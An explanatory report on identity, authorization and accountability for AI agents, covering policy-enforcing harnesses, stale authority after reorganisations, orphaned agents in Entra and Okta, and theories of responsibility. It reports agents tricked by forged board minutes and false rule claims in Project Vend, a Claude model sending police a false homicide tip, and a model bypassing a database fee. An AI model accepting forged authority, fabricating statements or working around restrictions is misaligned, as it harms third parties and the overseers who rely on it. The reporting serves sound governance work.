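NIST has not yet finished a guide to agent identity and authorization, so for now a company has to assemble its own system from existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply those standards to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that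 still describes the project as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further comments on a rolling basis. The centre has not yet drafted a project description.

### Enforcing the policy outside the model

Identity tokens control which systems an agent can reach, but not what it tells people once it has the information. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) addresses that problem with software around the model, which the paper calls a harness. It has four modules:

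1. The Gatekeeper reads the company's policy and records what each person may see. It is ordinary code and runs before the model does.
2. The Mediator, a call to the model, plans how to respond to each person, for example by granting a request or refusing it and offering something else. It receives the permissions as fixed facts.
3. The Workers are separate calls to the model, one for each person. Each sees only that person's messages, the shared context and the Mediator's plan.
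4. The ComplianceChecker, again ordinary code, inspects each reply. If a reply to an unauthorised person contains a listed secret, it substitutes a standard refusal. If a reply breaks a checkable instruction, it sends the error back for another attempt.

If Priya asks about salaries, the Gatekeeper marks her as unauthorised, the Mediator plans a refusal, and Priya's Worker writes it without seeing Ana's conversation. If the reply still contains a salary, the ComplianceChecker removes the reply.

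Fan and colleagues tested four models on the access and instruction tasks from Muses-Bench, first with the benchmark's ordinary set-up and then with Harness-MU. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Compatible instructions | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 93.2 → 98.2 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 91.4 → 98.1 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
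| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 83.4 → 96.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 42.2 → 91.2 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

Utility for authorised people rose by 28 to 39 points (0.28 to 0.39 on the paper's scale). The largest gain in accuracy in following instructions was 48.9 points, for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, when users' instructions were compatible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 5 points on the same task, so the strongest current models may have little to gain there. Even with the harness, GPT-4.1 nano failed about two in five authorised requests for information.

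The perfect privacy scores are almost guaranteed, because the ComplianceChecker blocks replies using the same rule that the test uses to count leaks. Both look for a listed secret in a reply to an unauthorised person, ignoring capitalisation. If the list contains "84,000", a reply of "eighty-four thousand" or "a bit under 85k" could pass both the check and the test. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised secrets may evade this kind of matching. Separating the conversations did little for privacy, since before the check was applied, the scores for all four models were within a point of those in the ordinary set-up.

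The gains in utility and accuracy are more convincing. Harness-MU has an advantage because the ComplianceChecker uses the benchmark's own tests to flag broken instructions to the model, but these corrections added only about 8 of GPT-4.1 nano's 48.9 points. Most of the rest probably comes from letting the model deal with one person at a time. That fits the earlier finding that models often serve authorised people better when nobody else is in the conversation.

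In the access test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Harness-MU used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the ordinary set-up. But it took 11% less time because the Workers run in parallel.

The harness also relies on the policy record being correct. In the tests, the benchmark supplied the true list of authorised people. If the company's record still names Priya as the approver, the Gatekeeper will enforce that error every time, even if the model has read the chief executive's email. Fan and colleagues' tests also did not include real users or actions that change other systems, such as deploying code.

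### Fixed checks and judgement

Sam's right of approval has to be enforced predictably. Fixed checks do this because persuasion can't change their result. If enforcement depends on a model's judgement, Sam can only estimate how often the model will enforce the right.

But a policy covers only what its writers foresaw. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments are specific to a task and can change every hour. An agent will therefore often have more access than its current task requires. The paper concludes that agents should respect the limits of their assignment even where no technical control enforces them, because real systems cannot match permissions to every task. This last claim may be too pessimistic, since Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that derive permissions from a task or plan,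 though these depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

Suppose Sam approves version 4.2 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent reads that one of its components has a serious flaw. On Thursday the approval is still valid and every fixed check passes, but a sensible agent would hold the release and ask Sam. This judgement is fairly safe because it only narrows what the agent does. The company could therefore let the model refuse or delay actions the rules allow, but never take actions they forbid. Too much caution also makes an agent less useful, as GPT-4.1 nano's low utility scores show, so the agent should tell Sam and Priya at once when it refuses or delays an action.

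The harder case is when the rules forbid something the company would want. If the live product fails at three in the morning and Sam is asleep, a fixed check for Sam's approval will block the repair. Letting the agent decide what counts as an emergency would give anyone who wants to skip Sam's approval a reason to call their request one. The company would do better to name a deputy in advance and give the deployment system a rule for accepting that person's approval.

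## What happens to an agent when roles and reporting lines change

Naming a deputy helps only while that person still holds the role. If the deputy moves to another team and nobody updates the rule, the deployment system will keep accepting that person's approval. The deputy's authority is then stale, meaning that an agent or system still acts on it after the organisation has withdrawn it. A deputy who had changed jobs would probably decline to sign, but the system can only check its records.

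### Where old authority survives

A chief executive can reassign release approval with one email. But the release agent's behaviour depends on records in at least six places, and the email doesn't update any of them.

| Place | What it may still hold | What brings it up to date |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Priya approves releases" | Someone edits the text |
| Memory | Notes from a year of Priya's approvals | Someone deletes the notes or marks them as out of date |
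| Access token | A right issued before the change | It expires, or an administrator revokes it |
| Standing approval | Priya's permission for a whole class of future changes | Sam cancels or renews it |
| Scheduled job | A weekly run that Priya set up | Someone edits the schedule |
| Sub-agent | A copy of the old instructions | Someone restarts it with the new ones |

Editing the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) is the obvious fix, but a conversation that began before the edit may still contain the old text. Memory is harder to correct because nobody wrote it as a rule. The agent may have stored dozens of notes that point to Priya, and *GroupMemBench* found that memory systems are poor at keeping track of changed decisions.

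Tokens expire, and an administrator can revoke some of them sooner. Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* includes a task that revokes all of a user's refresh tokens, which applications use to get new access tokens. This has limited effect in Priya's case, because an access token that the agent already has may work until it expires, and Priya can sign in again a minute later. If the agent has its own account, revoking Priya's tokens doesn't affect the agent's credentials.

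Some approvals should stay valid when authority moves, so organisations need a rule for which ones. If Priya approved version 5.0 on Friday and the agent deploys it on Monday, after Sam has taken over releases, the approval should still count because Priya had the authority at the time and had looked at that version. A standing approval also covers versions that nobody has written yet, so leaving it in force lets Priya decide releases that are now Sam's to decide. A sensible default would keep approvals of a particular version valid for a few days unless Sam objects, and cancel standing approvals on the day authority moves.

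### A fortnight after the reorganisation

Suppose the chief executive's email goes out on Monday 2 November, and this time nobody corrects the agent's instructions that afternoon. The agent has its own account with permission to deploy. The company has not yet built a separate check for Sam's approval, so it relies on the agent to get that approval.

| Date | What people change | What stays old | What the agent does |
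|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 30 Oct | Priya, still the approver, lets small text fixes go live without further requests until 30 November | Nothing yet | Stores the permission |
| Mon 2 Nov | The chief executive gives release approval to Sam | All six kinds of record | Carries on as before |
| Tue 3 Nov | IT removes the approval right from Priya's own account | The agent's instructions and its right to deploy | Carries on as before |
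| Wed 4 Nov | Nothing | The standing approval and the weekly job that uses it | Puts two text fixes live without asking Sam |
| Thu 5 Nov | Nothing | The instructions | Asks Priya about version 5.1, reads "fine from our side" as approval and deploys it |
| Fri 6 Nov | An engineer edits the instructions to name Sam | Memory, the standing approval and a testing sub-agent's copy of the instructions | Sends new requests to Sam |
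| Tue 10 Nov | Nothing | The sub-agent's copy | The sub-agent reports a failed security test to Priya alone |
| Wed 11 Nov | Nothing | The standing approval | Puts another text fix live without asking Sam |
| Thu 12 Nov | Sam approves version 5.2 | The standing approval | Deploys version 5.2 |
| Mon 16 Nov | Sam finds the standing approval in the log and cancels it; the engineer restarts the sub-agent | Some notes in memory | Asks Sam about text fixes too |

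Formal authority moved in one morning, but the instructions were wrong for four days and the standing approval lasted fourteen days. It would have lasted twenty-eight days if Sam had not read the log.

Nobody acted in bad faith on 5 November. Priya knew about the reorganisation and meant only that the product team was ready, but the agent took her friendly reply as approval because she was its usual approver. IT's work on Tuesday didn't prevent this, because Priya never used the right that IT removed. A deployment system that checked for Sam's approval would have held version 5.1 on Thursday, whatever the agent's instructions were.

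Priya's job title, department and manager also stayed the same throughout. Any software that watches staff records for changes had nothing to notice.

### Sponsors, technical owners and managers in Microsoft Entra

Identity services, which manage accounts and logins, have begun to offer tools for handing agents from one person to another. Microsoft Entra can give an AI agent its own identity and assign people to it in different roles. The sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose, and the owner handles its technical administration. An agent can also have a manager, as an employee would.

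| Role | Required? | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes, when someone creates the identity | Request access for the agent, disable it, delete it in a way that others can undo, change its sponsors | Cannot change settings or credentials, or switch the agent back on |
| Technical owner | No | Change settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, disable, restore or permanently delete the agent | Covers only the agents assigned to that owner |
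| Manager | No | Request access for the agent's user account, see which agents report to them | Cannot change or delete the agent |

If Priya set up the release agent as an ordinary user and named nobody else, Entra made Priya its sponsor by default.

A sponsor can disable an agent but not re-enable it. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* records that Microsoft's documentation listed re-enabling among the sponsor's powers until a correction in September 2026. The limit matters most to someone who has just inherited an agent. A new sponsor with doubts can disable it at once, but needs a technical owner or an administrator to re-enable it, and the agent may not have a technical owner.

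An administrator can build a workflow that runs when a sponsor moves or leaves. Microsoft supplies a template for each case to customers with a licence for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. With the default settings, the template for leavers does the following:

1. It starts on the employee's leaving date.
2. It emails the sponsor's manager about the change.
3. It emails anyone who shares the sponsorship.
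4. It looks up the sponsor's manager, finds every agent the employee sponsors, adds the manager as a sponsor of each and removes the employee.

The template for role changes has the same tasks. It starts when a chosen field in the employee's record changes, or when the employee joins or leaves a particular group. In both cases, the transfer works only if the manager field is filled in.

### Whether sponsorship moves by itself

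Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether transferring an agent's sponsorship requires a workflow. *Manage agent identities in your organization* and an overview of agent governance both describe the transfer as automatic whenever a sponsor leaves. Microsoft's instructions for administrators, however, describe it as a task that an administrator selects when building a mover or leaver workflow.

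The age of the text probably explains part of the conflict. In an earlier version of those instructions, Microsoft listed only two sponsor tasks, both emails, so it added the transfer task later. When Microsoft announced the templates, it described them as the way to transfer sponsorship automatically. "Automatically" most plausibly means that nobody has to move each agent by hand once the workflow exists.

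Simform, a consultancy that builds agent systems on Microsoft's platform, also concluded that the transfer happens only through a configured task. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March, and the head of department leaves in June, so the manager field is empty when the finance manager leaves in September. Microsoft documents no fallback for that case, and the agent keeps running under the former finance manager's name.

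A company should therefore assume it has to configure the transfer. It can check this by making a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent, marking the account as a leaver and seeing who the agent's sponsor is the next day.

None of this would have helped in November, because Priya had not left and nothing in Priya's staff record had changed, so the usual triggers would not have started either template. If an administrator had forced the transfer, the sponsorship would have gone up the reporting line to the chief executive, although the authority had moved sideways to Sam. Priya may still be the right sponsor, since the agent exists mainly to get product releases out. Only release approval moved, and none of Entra's three roles records who holds it.

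If sponsorship should follow a job, a company can make a group the sponsor instead of a person. The group might contain whoever is currently head of product, with the directory determining its membership from staff records. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* says that Entra may take up to 24 hours to recognise a new member's sponsorship.

### A sponsor who does not know

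Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that when an employee leaves and sponsorship of an agent passes automatically to their manager, the manager is not told unless the company has set up notifications. The agent then keeps all its permissions, but nobody knows that they are now responsible for it. Microsoft calls this "orphaned accountability".

The problem is hard to spot from the directory because every agent there has a sponsor who still works for the company. But a manager who has never heard of an agent cannot explain its decisions. So whichever of Microsoft's accounts is right, a company needs the workflow, either to move the sponsorship or to tell someone that it has moved.

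An email may not be enough, because although Microsoft presents the notices as a way to get human acknowledgement, none of the three tasks includes a request for a reply. In Microsoft's sample message, the manager learns that a colleague has moved and that they have taken over the colleague's agents, but the message doesn't name the agents or list what they can do. Administrators can rewrite it, and a useful version would identify each agent, the systems it can change and its next scheduled action. The company could also disable any agent whose new sponsor hasn't replied within a week, or pass it to someone more senior if other teams depend on it.

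Entra already treats silence this way for access granted through an access package, a bundle of permissions that can have an end date. As the date approaches, according to Microsoft, the sponsor receives reminders and may ask for an extension, which can require fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a good default for forgotten agents, but it can also cut off a useful agent whose sponsor forgets to respond. If the release agent's access to the hosting budget came from such a package, Ana might not learn that it had expired until the cost forecasts stopped.

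### Okta and a draft standard

Okta, a rival identity provider, doesn't require an agent to have an owner, but its *Add AI agents manually* recommends at least two, so that one remains if the other leaves. A company that follows this advice is better protected against later departures than one that only meets Microsoft's requirement to name someone when the agent is created. A company using Entra can get the same protection by appointing a second sponsor.

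When an administrator deactivates an agent in Okta, its ownership and credentials stay unchanged, so the company can investigate without having to rebuild the agent afterwards. If the agent's traffic passes through Okta's gateway, Okta also blocks requests that use unexpired access tokens. The agent must authenticate again once an administrator reactivates it.

A company may use several identity systems, and a correction in one doesn't necessarily reach the others. *SCIM Agent Resource* (Wahl, 2026) proposes a common format for agent records, based on an existing standard for copying staff accounts between cloud services. The format includes a list of owners, defined as the people responsible for the agent. It is only a draft, and it would copy outdated names between systems as well as correct ones.

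### How many agents are orphaned

An orphaned agent keeps running with working access after the person responsible for it has left or changed roles. Reliable counts of such agents are scarce. Security vendors fund most of the surveys, and many of these vendors sell tools for finding accounts that nobody owns. Surveys of security staff also measure what staff believe about their company's agents, which may be quite different from what an inventory would find.

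Definitions of ownership also differ. Rencore, which sells governance software, treats an agent identity with no registered owner as a risk because nobody is technically accountable for it. Entra requires a sponsor but makes technical owners optional, so the same agent could count as ownerless in one report and properly sponsored in another.

The number of agents suggests that the problem is more than occasional. Simform cites an earnings call in which Microsoft reported nearly 40 million agents registered in Agent 365, across tens of thousands of companies, two months after launch. That is very roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company on average, although a few very large customers may account for most of them. If a company has 1,000 agents with one sponsor each, 12% of its staff leave each year, and sponsors leave at the same rate as everyone else, about ten agents lose their sponsor every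 month. That doesn't count sponsors who change jobs internally.

Microsoft provides a command for giving a new owner to orphaned agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The new owner gets access to all the agent's components, including the right to delete them, and the previous owner loses access (Microsoft, 2026). The command suggests that customers end up with orphaned agents, but it does not show how often.

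Regular reviews should catch some of what transfers miss. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers that companies could require sponsors to confirm periodically that their agents were still needed, but had to manage this manually for the time being. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* has since recorded preview features that automate these confirmations and enforce a minimum number of sponsors. Another preview policy notifies owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455.

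The inactivity policy should remove abandoned drafts, but it would never flag the release agent, whose weekly job keeps it active long after its sponsor has left. Orphaned agents that are still running can do more damage than idle ones. To find them, a company could compare its list of sponsors with its staff list to see who has left, then ask each remaining sponsor what their agents do to see who has inherited one without knowing it.

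### When someone lies about who is in charge

An agent must accept that authority sometimes changes, or it will keep following instructions from people who no longer have it. But this means someone could mislead the agent by announcing a change that never happened.

In Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent called Claudius run small shops in its offices. In the second phase, Claudius worked under a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that someone called "Big Mihir" had been elected as the new manager. Staff were choosing a name for the CEO agent at the time, and Claudius mistook this for the election of a manager. Accounts differ on whether Claudius had removed Seymour from control before people stepped in.

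The Wall Street Journal ran a similar machine in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and must stop charging. No such rule existed, but Claudius cut every price to zero, and the business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

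Anthropic then supplied a newer model and added another agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius, which worked for a while. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, responded with a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

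Claudius could have started by checking where Seymour's authority came from. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had set up both agents, so a real change of command should have come from them as new instructions. A customer who wanted free snacks had no authority to make that change by posting a file in the chat. With suitable tools, Claudius could also have searched Delaware's public register for the supposed corporation, or written to one of the named directors at an address from the staff directory. Barry's claim was easier to test, because Claudius could have asked the newspaper's compliance staff. A rule about identities was also a weak reason to give away crisps.

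The supervisor added little protection because it received the claim from Claudius and apparently had no separate way to check it. A supervising agent needs its own source of information about who is in charge.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up. They also noted that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. A full context window could well explain the first breakdown, which followed days of haggling, including more than 140 messages with Long. It explains the forged minutes less well, because even an agent that remembered every instruction couldn't have told from the file whether a board had met.

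The newsroom trial was an attempt to break the agent, and only snacks were at stake. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Sonnet 4.5, which are both now more than a year old. Newer models may be much harder to fool, and one trial can't show how often such a trick would work in an ordinary office. But an agent that runs a business well can still be fooled. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own shops had earned steady weekly profits since October, so Claudius was already a competent shopkeeper elsewhere when the coup against Seymour took place.

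The release agent faces the same difficulty with a true announcement. If Sam pastes the chief executive's email into the chat on 2 November, the agent receives text saying that somebody else is now in charge, much like the forged minutes. If it accepts such text, anyone could take it over, but if it ignores the email, it will keep asking Priya. The agent should instead look up the current approver in a record that only a few named people can edit. If the record still names Priya, the agent should hold the release and ask one of those people whether the email or the record is right.

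### How often to check

An agent that looks up its approver more often spends less time acting on outdated authority. Suppose it checks the record every *T* hours and takes *r* actions an hour that depend on the answer. If a change is equally likely at any moment between checks, the agent takes on average *rT*/2 actions on the old authority before it notices. At four actions an hour, that is 48 actions if it checks once a day, two if it checks every hour, and almost none if it checks before every action.

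These figures depend on someone updating the record as soon as authority changes. In the November timeline, the instructions were updated four days late, so an agent that checked them before every action during those days would still have found Priya's name.

Looking up a name in the record might take a twentieth of a second, or about five seconds for the 96 actions the agent takes in a day. Asking Sam to confirm each action might take 40 minutes, or 64 hours of waiting for each day's work, and Sam would also develop prompt fatigue. The agent should therefore look up the record before every action that matters, and ask Sam only about decisions that are Sam's to make.

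Alternatively, the identity system can send an alert when something changes. C1, an identity security vendor, describes a protocol for this, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, and says the OpenID Foundation approved three related specifications in September 2025. Alerts remove most of the delay without constant lookups, but someone still has to enter the change, and a company would have to add release approval to the records that trigger an alert.

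Frequent checks also make the agent depend on the system that answers them. C1 argues that during an Entra outage of more than 12 hours in October 2025, agents controlled by Entra were either locked out or running without governance. C1 sells competing technology, but any company that relies on live checks has to decide what its agents do when a check fails. The release agent could keep reading the calendar under its last known permissions, since little can go wrong. A new version can usually wait 12 hours for Sam. Waiting is more dangerous if a faulty release has locked customers out of their accounts, so Sam could authorise the agent in advance to restore the previous version during an outage and report it afterwards.

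## Who answers when several teams share an AI decision

Suppose a faulty release, version 5.4, locks customers out for six hours until the agent restores the previous version. On Monday the chief executive asks who let it go live. Priya wanted it out before a holiday sale. Priya's team had told the agent to leave minor warnings out of its summaries, and one of the omitted warnings was about logins. An engineer who has since moved to another team had set the threshold for "minor" in the spring. Ana had refused to pay for a longer test. Sam read the summary and approved the release. None of these decisions explains the outage on its own.

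An inquiry like this can end with nobody answering for the decision, or with the wrong person doing so. Three well-known concepts offer possible explanations: the problem of many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone. Each points to a different cause, although people often treat them as a single complaint about AI. A company that settles on the wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing.

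### Too many contributors

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. He did not accept "someone else would have done it anyway" as a general excuse. Two common alternatives are to blame whoever is at the top, who may have had little influence on the decision, or to blame everyone, which treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the policy through.

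Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software faults, missing hardware safeguards, weak testing and obscure error messages that operators saw too often to take seriously. Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" as a separate obstacle to accountability. When people can plausibly blame the computer, they may stop looking for anyone else at fault, even though a computer cannot be held to account by a board.

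The best objection, suggested by Thompson's own method, is that an inquiry takes longer when many people contributed to a decision but can still succeed. With a good record of who changed what, the chief executive can examine the contributions to version 5.4 one at a time. Hiding warnings from the person who approves releases looks much worse than declining to pay for a longer test.

The method is less useful when everyone acted reasonably. If login warnings really were minor in the spring, because the company used a different login system then, the record lists several people, none of whom was at fault. The chief executive can still require one of them to explain what happened, because accountability does not require proof that someone behaved badly.

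If the "many hands" explanation is right, the use of AI matters very little. Responsibility for the outage would be just as hard to assign if an ordinary script had deployed version 5.4, and harder with each additional team that had a say in the script.

### A system nobody could predict

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias traces the problem to the machine itself. He argues that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows this and explains it to the operator in the manual. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame either, and the machine cannot be held responsible. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines or accept this gap in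 responsibility, and he did not consider stopping realistic.

A different version of the story shows how this differs from the problem of many hands. In this version, nobody hid any warnings, the tests were adequate, and Sam had good reason to trust the summary, but the agent misread the log and wrote that logins worked. A perfect record of everyone's contributions would not help the chief executive, because none of them controlled what the agent wrote.

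In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, disputed the argument. She argued that human choices determine whether a gap opens. People decide how to design and test a system, when to use it and which duties go with those decisions, and the technology does not force them to leave the duties unassigned.

Her objection applies well to the release agent. The company can measure how often the agent's summaries are wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones will be. If tests find one bad summary in fifty and the company makes 200 releases a year, it should expect about four bad summaries in that time. The chief executive can ask whoever decided to connect the agent to the live product why four a year was acceptable.

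Matthias's defenders could reply that someone can answer for a risk without deserving blame for the harm. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That seems right, but it leaves a gap only in moral blame, and a company mostly needs accountability.

The idea still helps predict how people will argue about responsibility. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) write that weapons manufacturers usually say the end user is responsible, while commanders may point to the system's limitations or malfunctions. Similarly, after a misread log, the software company might blame the model's supplier, and the supplier might reply that it never advised anyone to release software based on a summary.

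### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver.

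In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, opens with the crash and asks whether the safety driver, the engineers or the company's leaders were responsible. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

The Uber case also supports an objection to Elish, that a concept excusing whoever was nearest could excuse real carelessness. Investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. But Uber had given the driver a job that people do badly, which is to watch a machine that rarely needs help and react within seconds when it does.

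*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that responsibility should go to people who have both discretion and reason to fear punishment. This helps distinguish them from people in a moral crumple zone, who have reason to fear punishment but no discretion. If Sam delegates approvals to a junior engineer with orders to sign whatever passes the tests, the engineer is plainly in a moral crumple zone. Sam's own case is harder, because Sam could have refused version 5.4, but the summary gave no reason to, and nobody had told Sam that the summary left things out.

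If the crumple-zone idea is right, Sam will take most of the blame regardless, because Sam's name is on the approval. The same would apply to the junior engineer.

A critic on the website AIhub thinks Elish's idea covers only part of what such workers take on. These workers also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the system gets credit for being reliable. Suppose Sam's team catches ten misleading summaries a quarter and quietly fixes them. The agent then looks dependable in the company's figures, and when the team misses a misleading summary, security seems to have become careless.

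### Whether reviewers catch the errors

How much blame Sam deserves depends partly on whether a competent person in Sam's place would have noticed the problem, and experiments suggest that many would not have.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

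These radiologists had the image in front of them and could have ignored the suggestion. Sam has to open the test log to see anything comparable, so Sam's odds may well be worse.

Companies often respond by adding a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 54% of errors, as the experienced radiologists did, and the two err independently, both will miss about 29% of errors (0.54 × 0.54). But two people who read the same summary do not err independently. If the summary leaves out the login warning, neither reviewer sees it, and the second signature adds very little except another person who can be held responsible. The company would do better to give the second reviewer the log instead of the summary.

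Human review can help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to do well where the human was the stronger of the two. This suggests asking Sam for information the agent lacks, such as whether a big customer is moving its data that night, rather than having Sam repeat the agent's checks.

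Most of those experiments used systems much weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 good summaries in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Athey and colleagues' worry about people ceasing to pay attention applies here too.

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether human oversight can replace explainability, the ability to see why a system recommended something. The resulting article, *AI Explainability*, identifies the danger as rubber-stamping. A reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation can only accept or refuse it, and refusing everything would defeat the purpose of having the system. The 2026 panel considered whether responsible AI practices should cover effects on the workforce as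 well as risks from the systems, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*. The experiments deserve more weight on how well reviewers perform, because the panels offer expert opinion rather than measurements.

### Whom people blame

Research on blame does not consistently support Elish's idea, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) does. According to the paper, simply pairing an employee with an AI system can lead other people to hold that employee mainly responsible for an error, even when it came largely from the model or the system around it. In the paper's account, this may prevent responsibility gaps, but it may also lead to unfair blame and cause companies to learn the wrong lesson from a failure. For example, if everyone agrees that Sam was careless, the company may not examine the rule that hid the warning.

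By contrast, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reported that AI input diffused the responsibility people attributed to users for racially biased decisions. Fortune (2026) describes BCG research in which human staff were more likely to blame AI for workplace mistakes at companies that put AI "employees" on their organisation charts.

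How a company presents its software may account for some of the difference. Calling it an employee and putting it on the organisation chart invites people to blame it as they would a colleague, while presenting it as a tool makes the user the obvious person to blame. It may also matter who is judging. A worker explaining a mistake has a motive to blame the AI, but a customer who lost access to an account probably does not care which part of the company failed. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

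*From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared several arrangements of workplace AI and found that workers' concerns about accountability, control and explanation took different forms depending on who had the authority to decide. If the agent recommends and Sam approves, Sam will probably want to see its reasons. If the agent deploys text fixes on its own and Sam learns of them later, Sam may care more about being able to undo them and not having to defend decisions Sam didn't make.

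### Four questions about three failures

To tell the three ideas apart in a real case, it helps to ask who gave the instruction, who granted access, who could have stopped the action and who answered for it publicly.

| | False police tip, July 2026 | Break-ins during security tests | Amazon cloud outage, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction? | Anthropic set an open-ended task, and the model chose what to do | Anthropic, using tests that a partner had built | Amazon engineers |
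| Who granted access? | Anthropic, by running the test on live websites | Nobody on purpose; a misunderstanding left the tests online | Amazon, through a role that allowed too much |
| Who could have stopped it? | Whoever wrote the test's rules | Either company, by checking the connection | A second engineer, if the change had needed one |
| Who answered publicly? | Anthropic, 83 days later | Anthropic | Amazon, which blamed user error |

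On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the rules, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything "destructive", but not from submitting forms.

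The idea of a responsibility gap doesn't fit this case. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted a false witness statement in a murder case, but the company could have foreseen that a model performing tasks on random web pages would sooner or later fill in a form that mattered to someone, and letting the test run on live sites was a choice. The crumple-zone idea doesn't fit either, because Anthropic answered as a company and attributed the behaviour to the model, which in its view was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

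Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, after 72 days. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company had been reviewing old test records since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones such as this until last. That order was sensible, but it left a false statement in police records for ten weeks.

Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police, who say they were notified on 7 October; Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October. The company says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review, but the police say it shut down the test on 28 September, the day it found the tip. Someone at Anthropic evidently had the authority to stop the test immediately, while telling the police had to wait for a review. A company can avoid this delay by naming in advance who must warn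 outsiders and by not making the warning depend on a finished investigation.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The department had no part in setting up the test, yet its spam filter kept the tip from reaching detectives.

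Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and several other kinds of unintended action. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In one, a researcher at the company asked for help with a statistics project, and Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours to "persistence", Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it should stop, although in this case the researcher, as the nearest human, would have been easy to blame.

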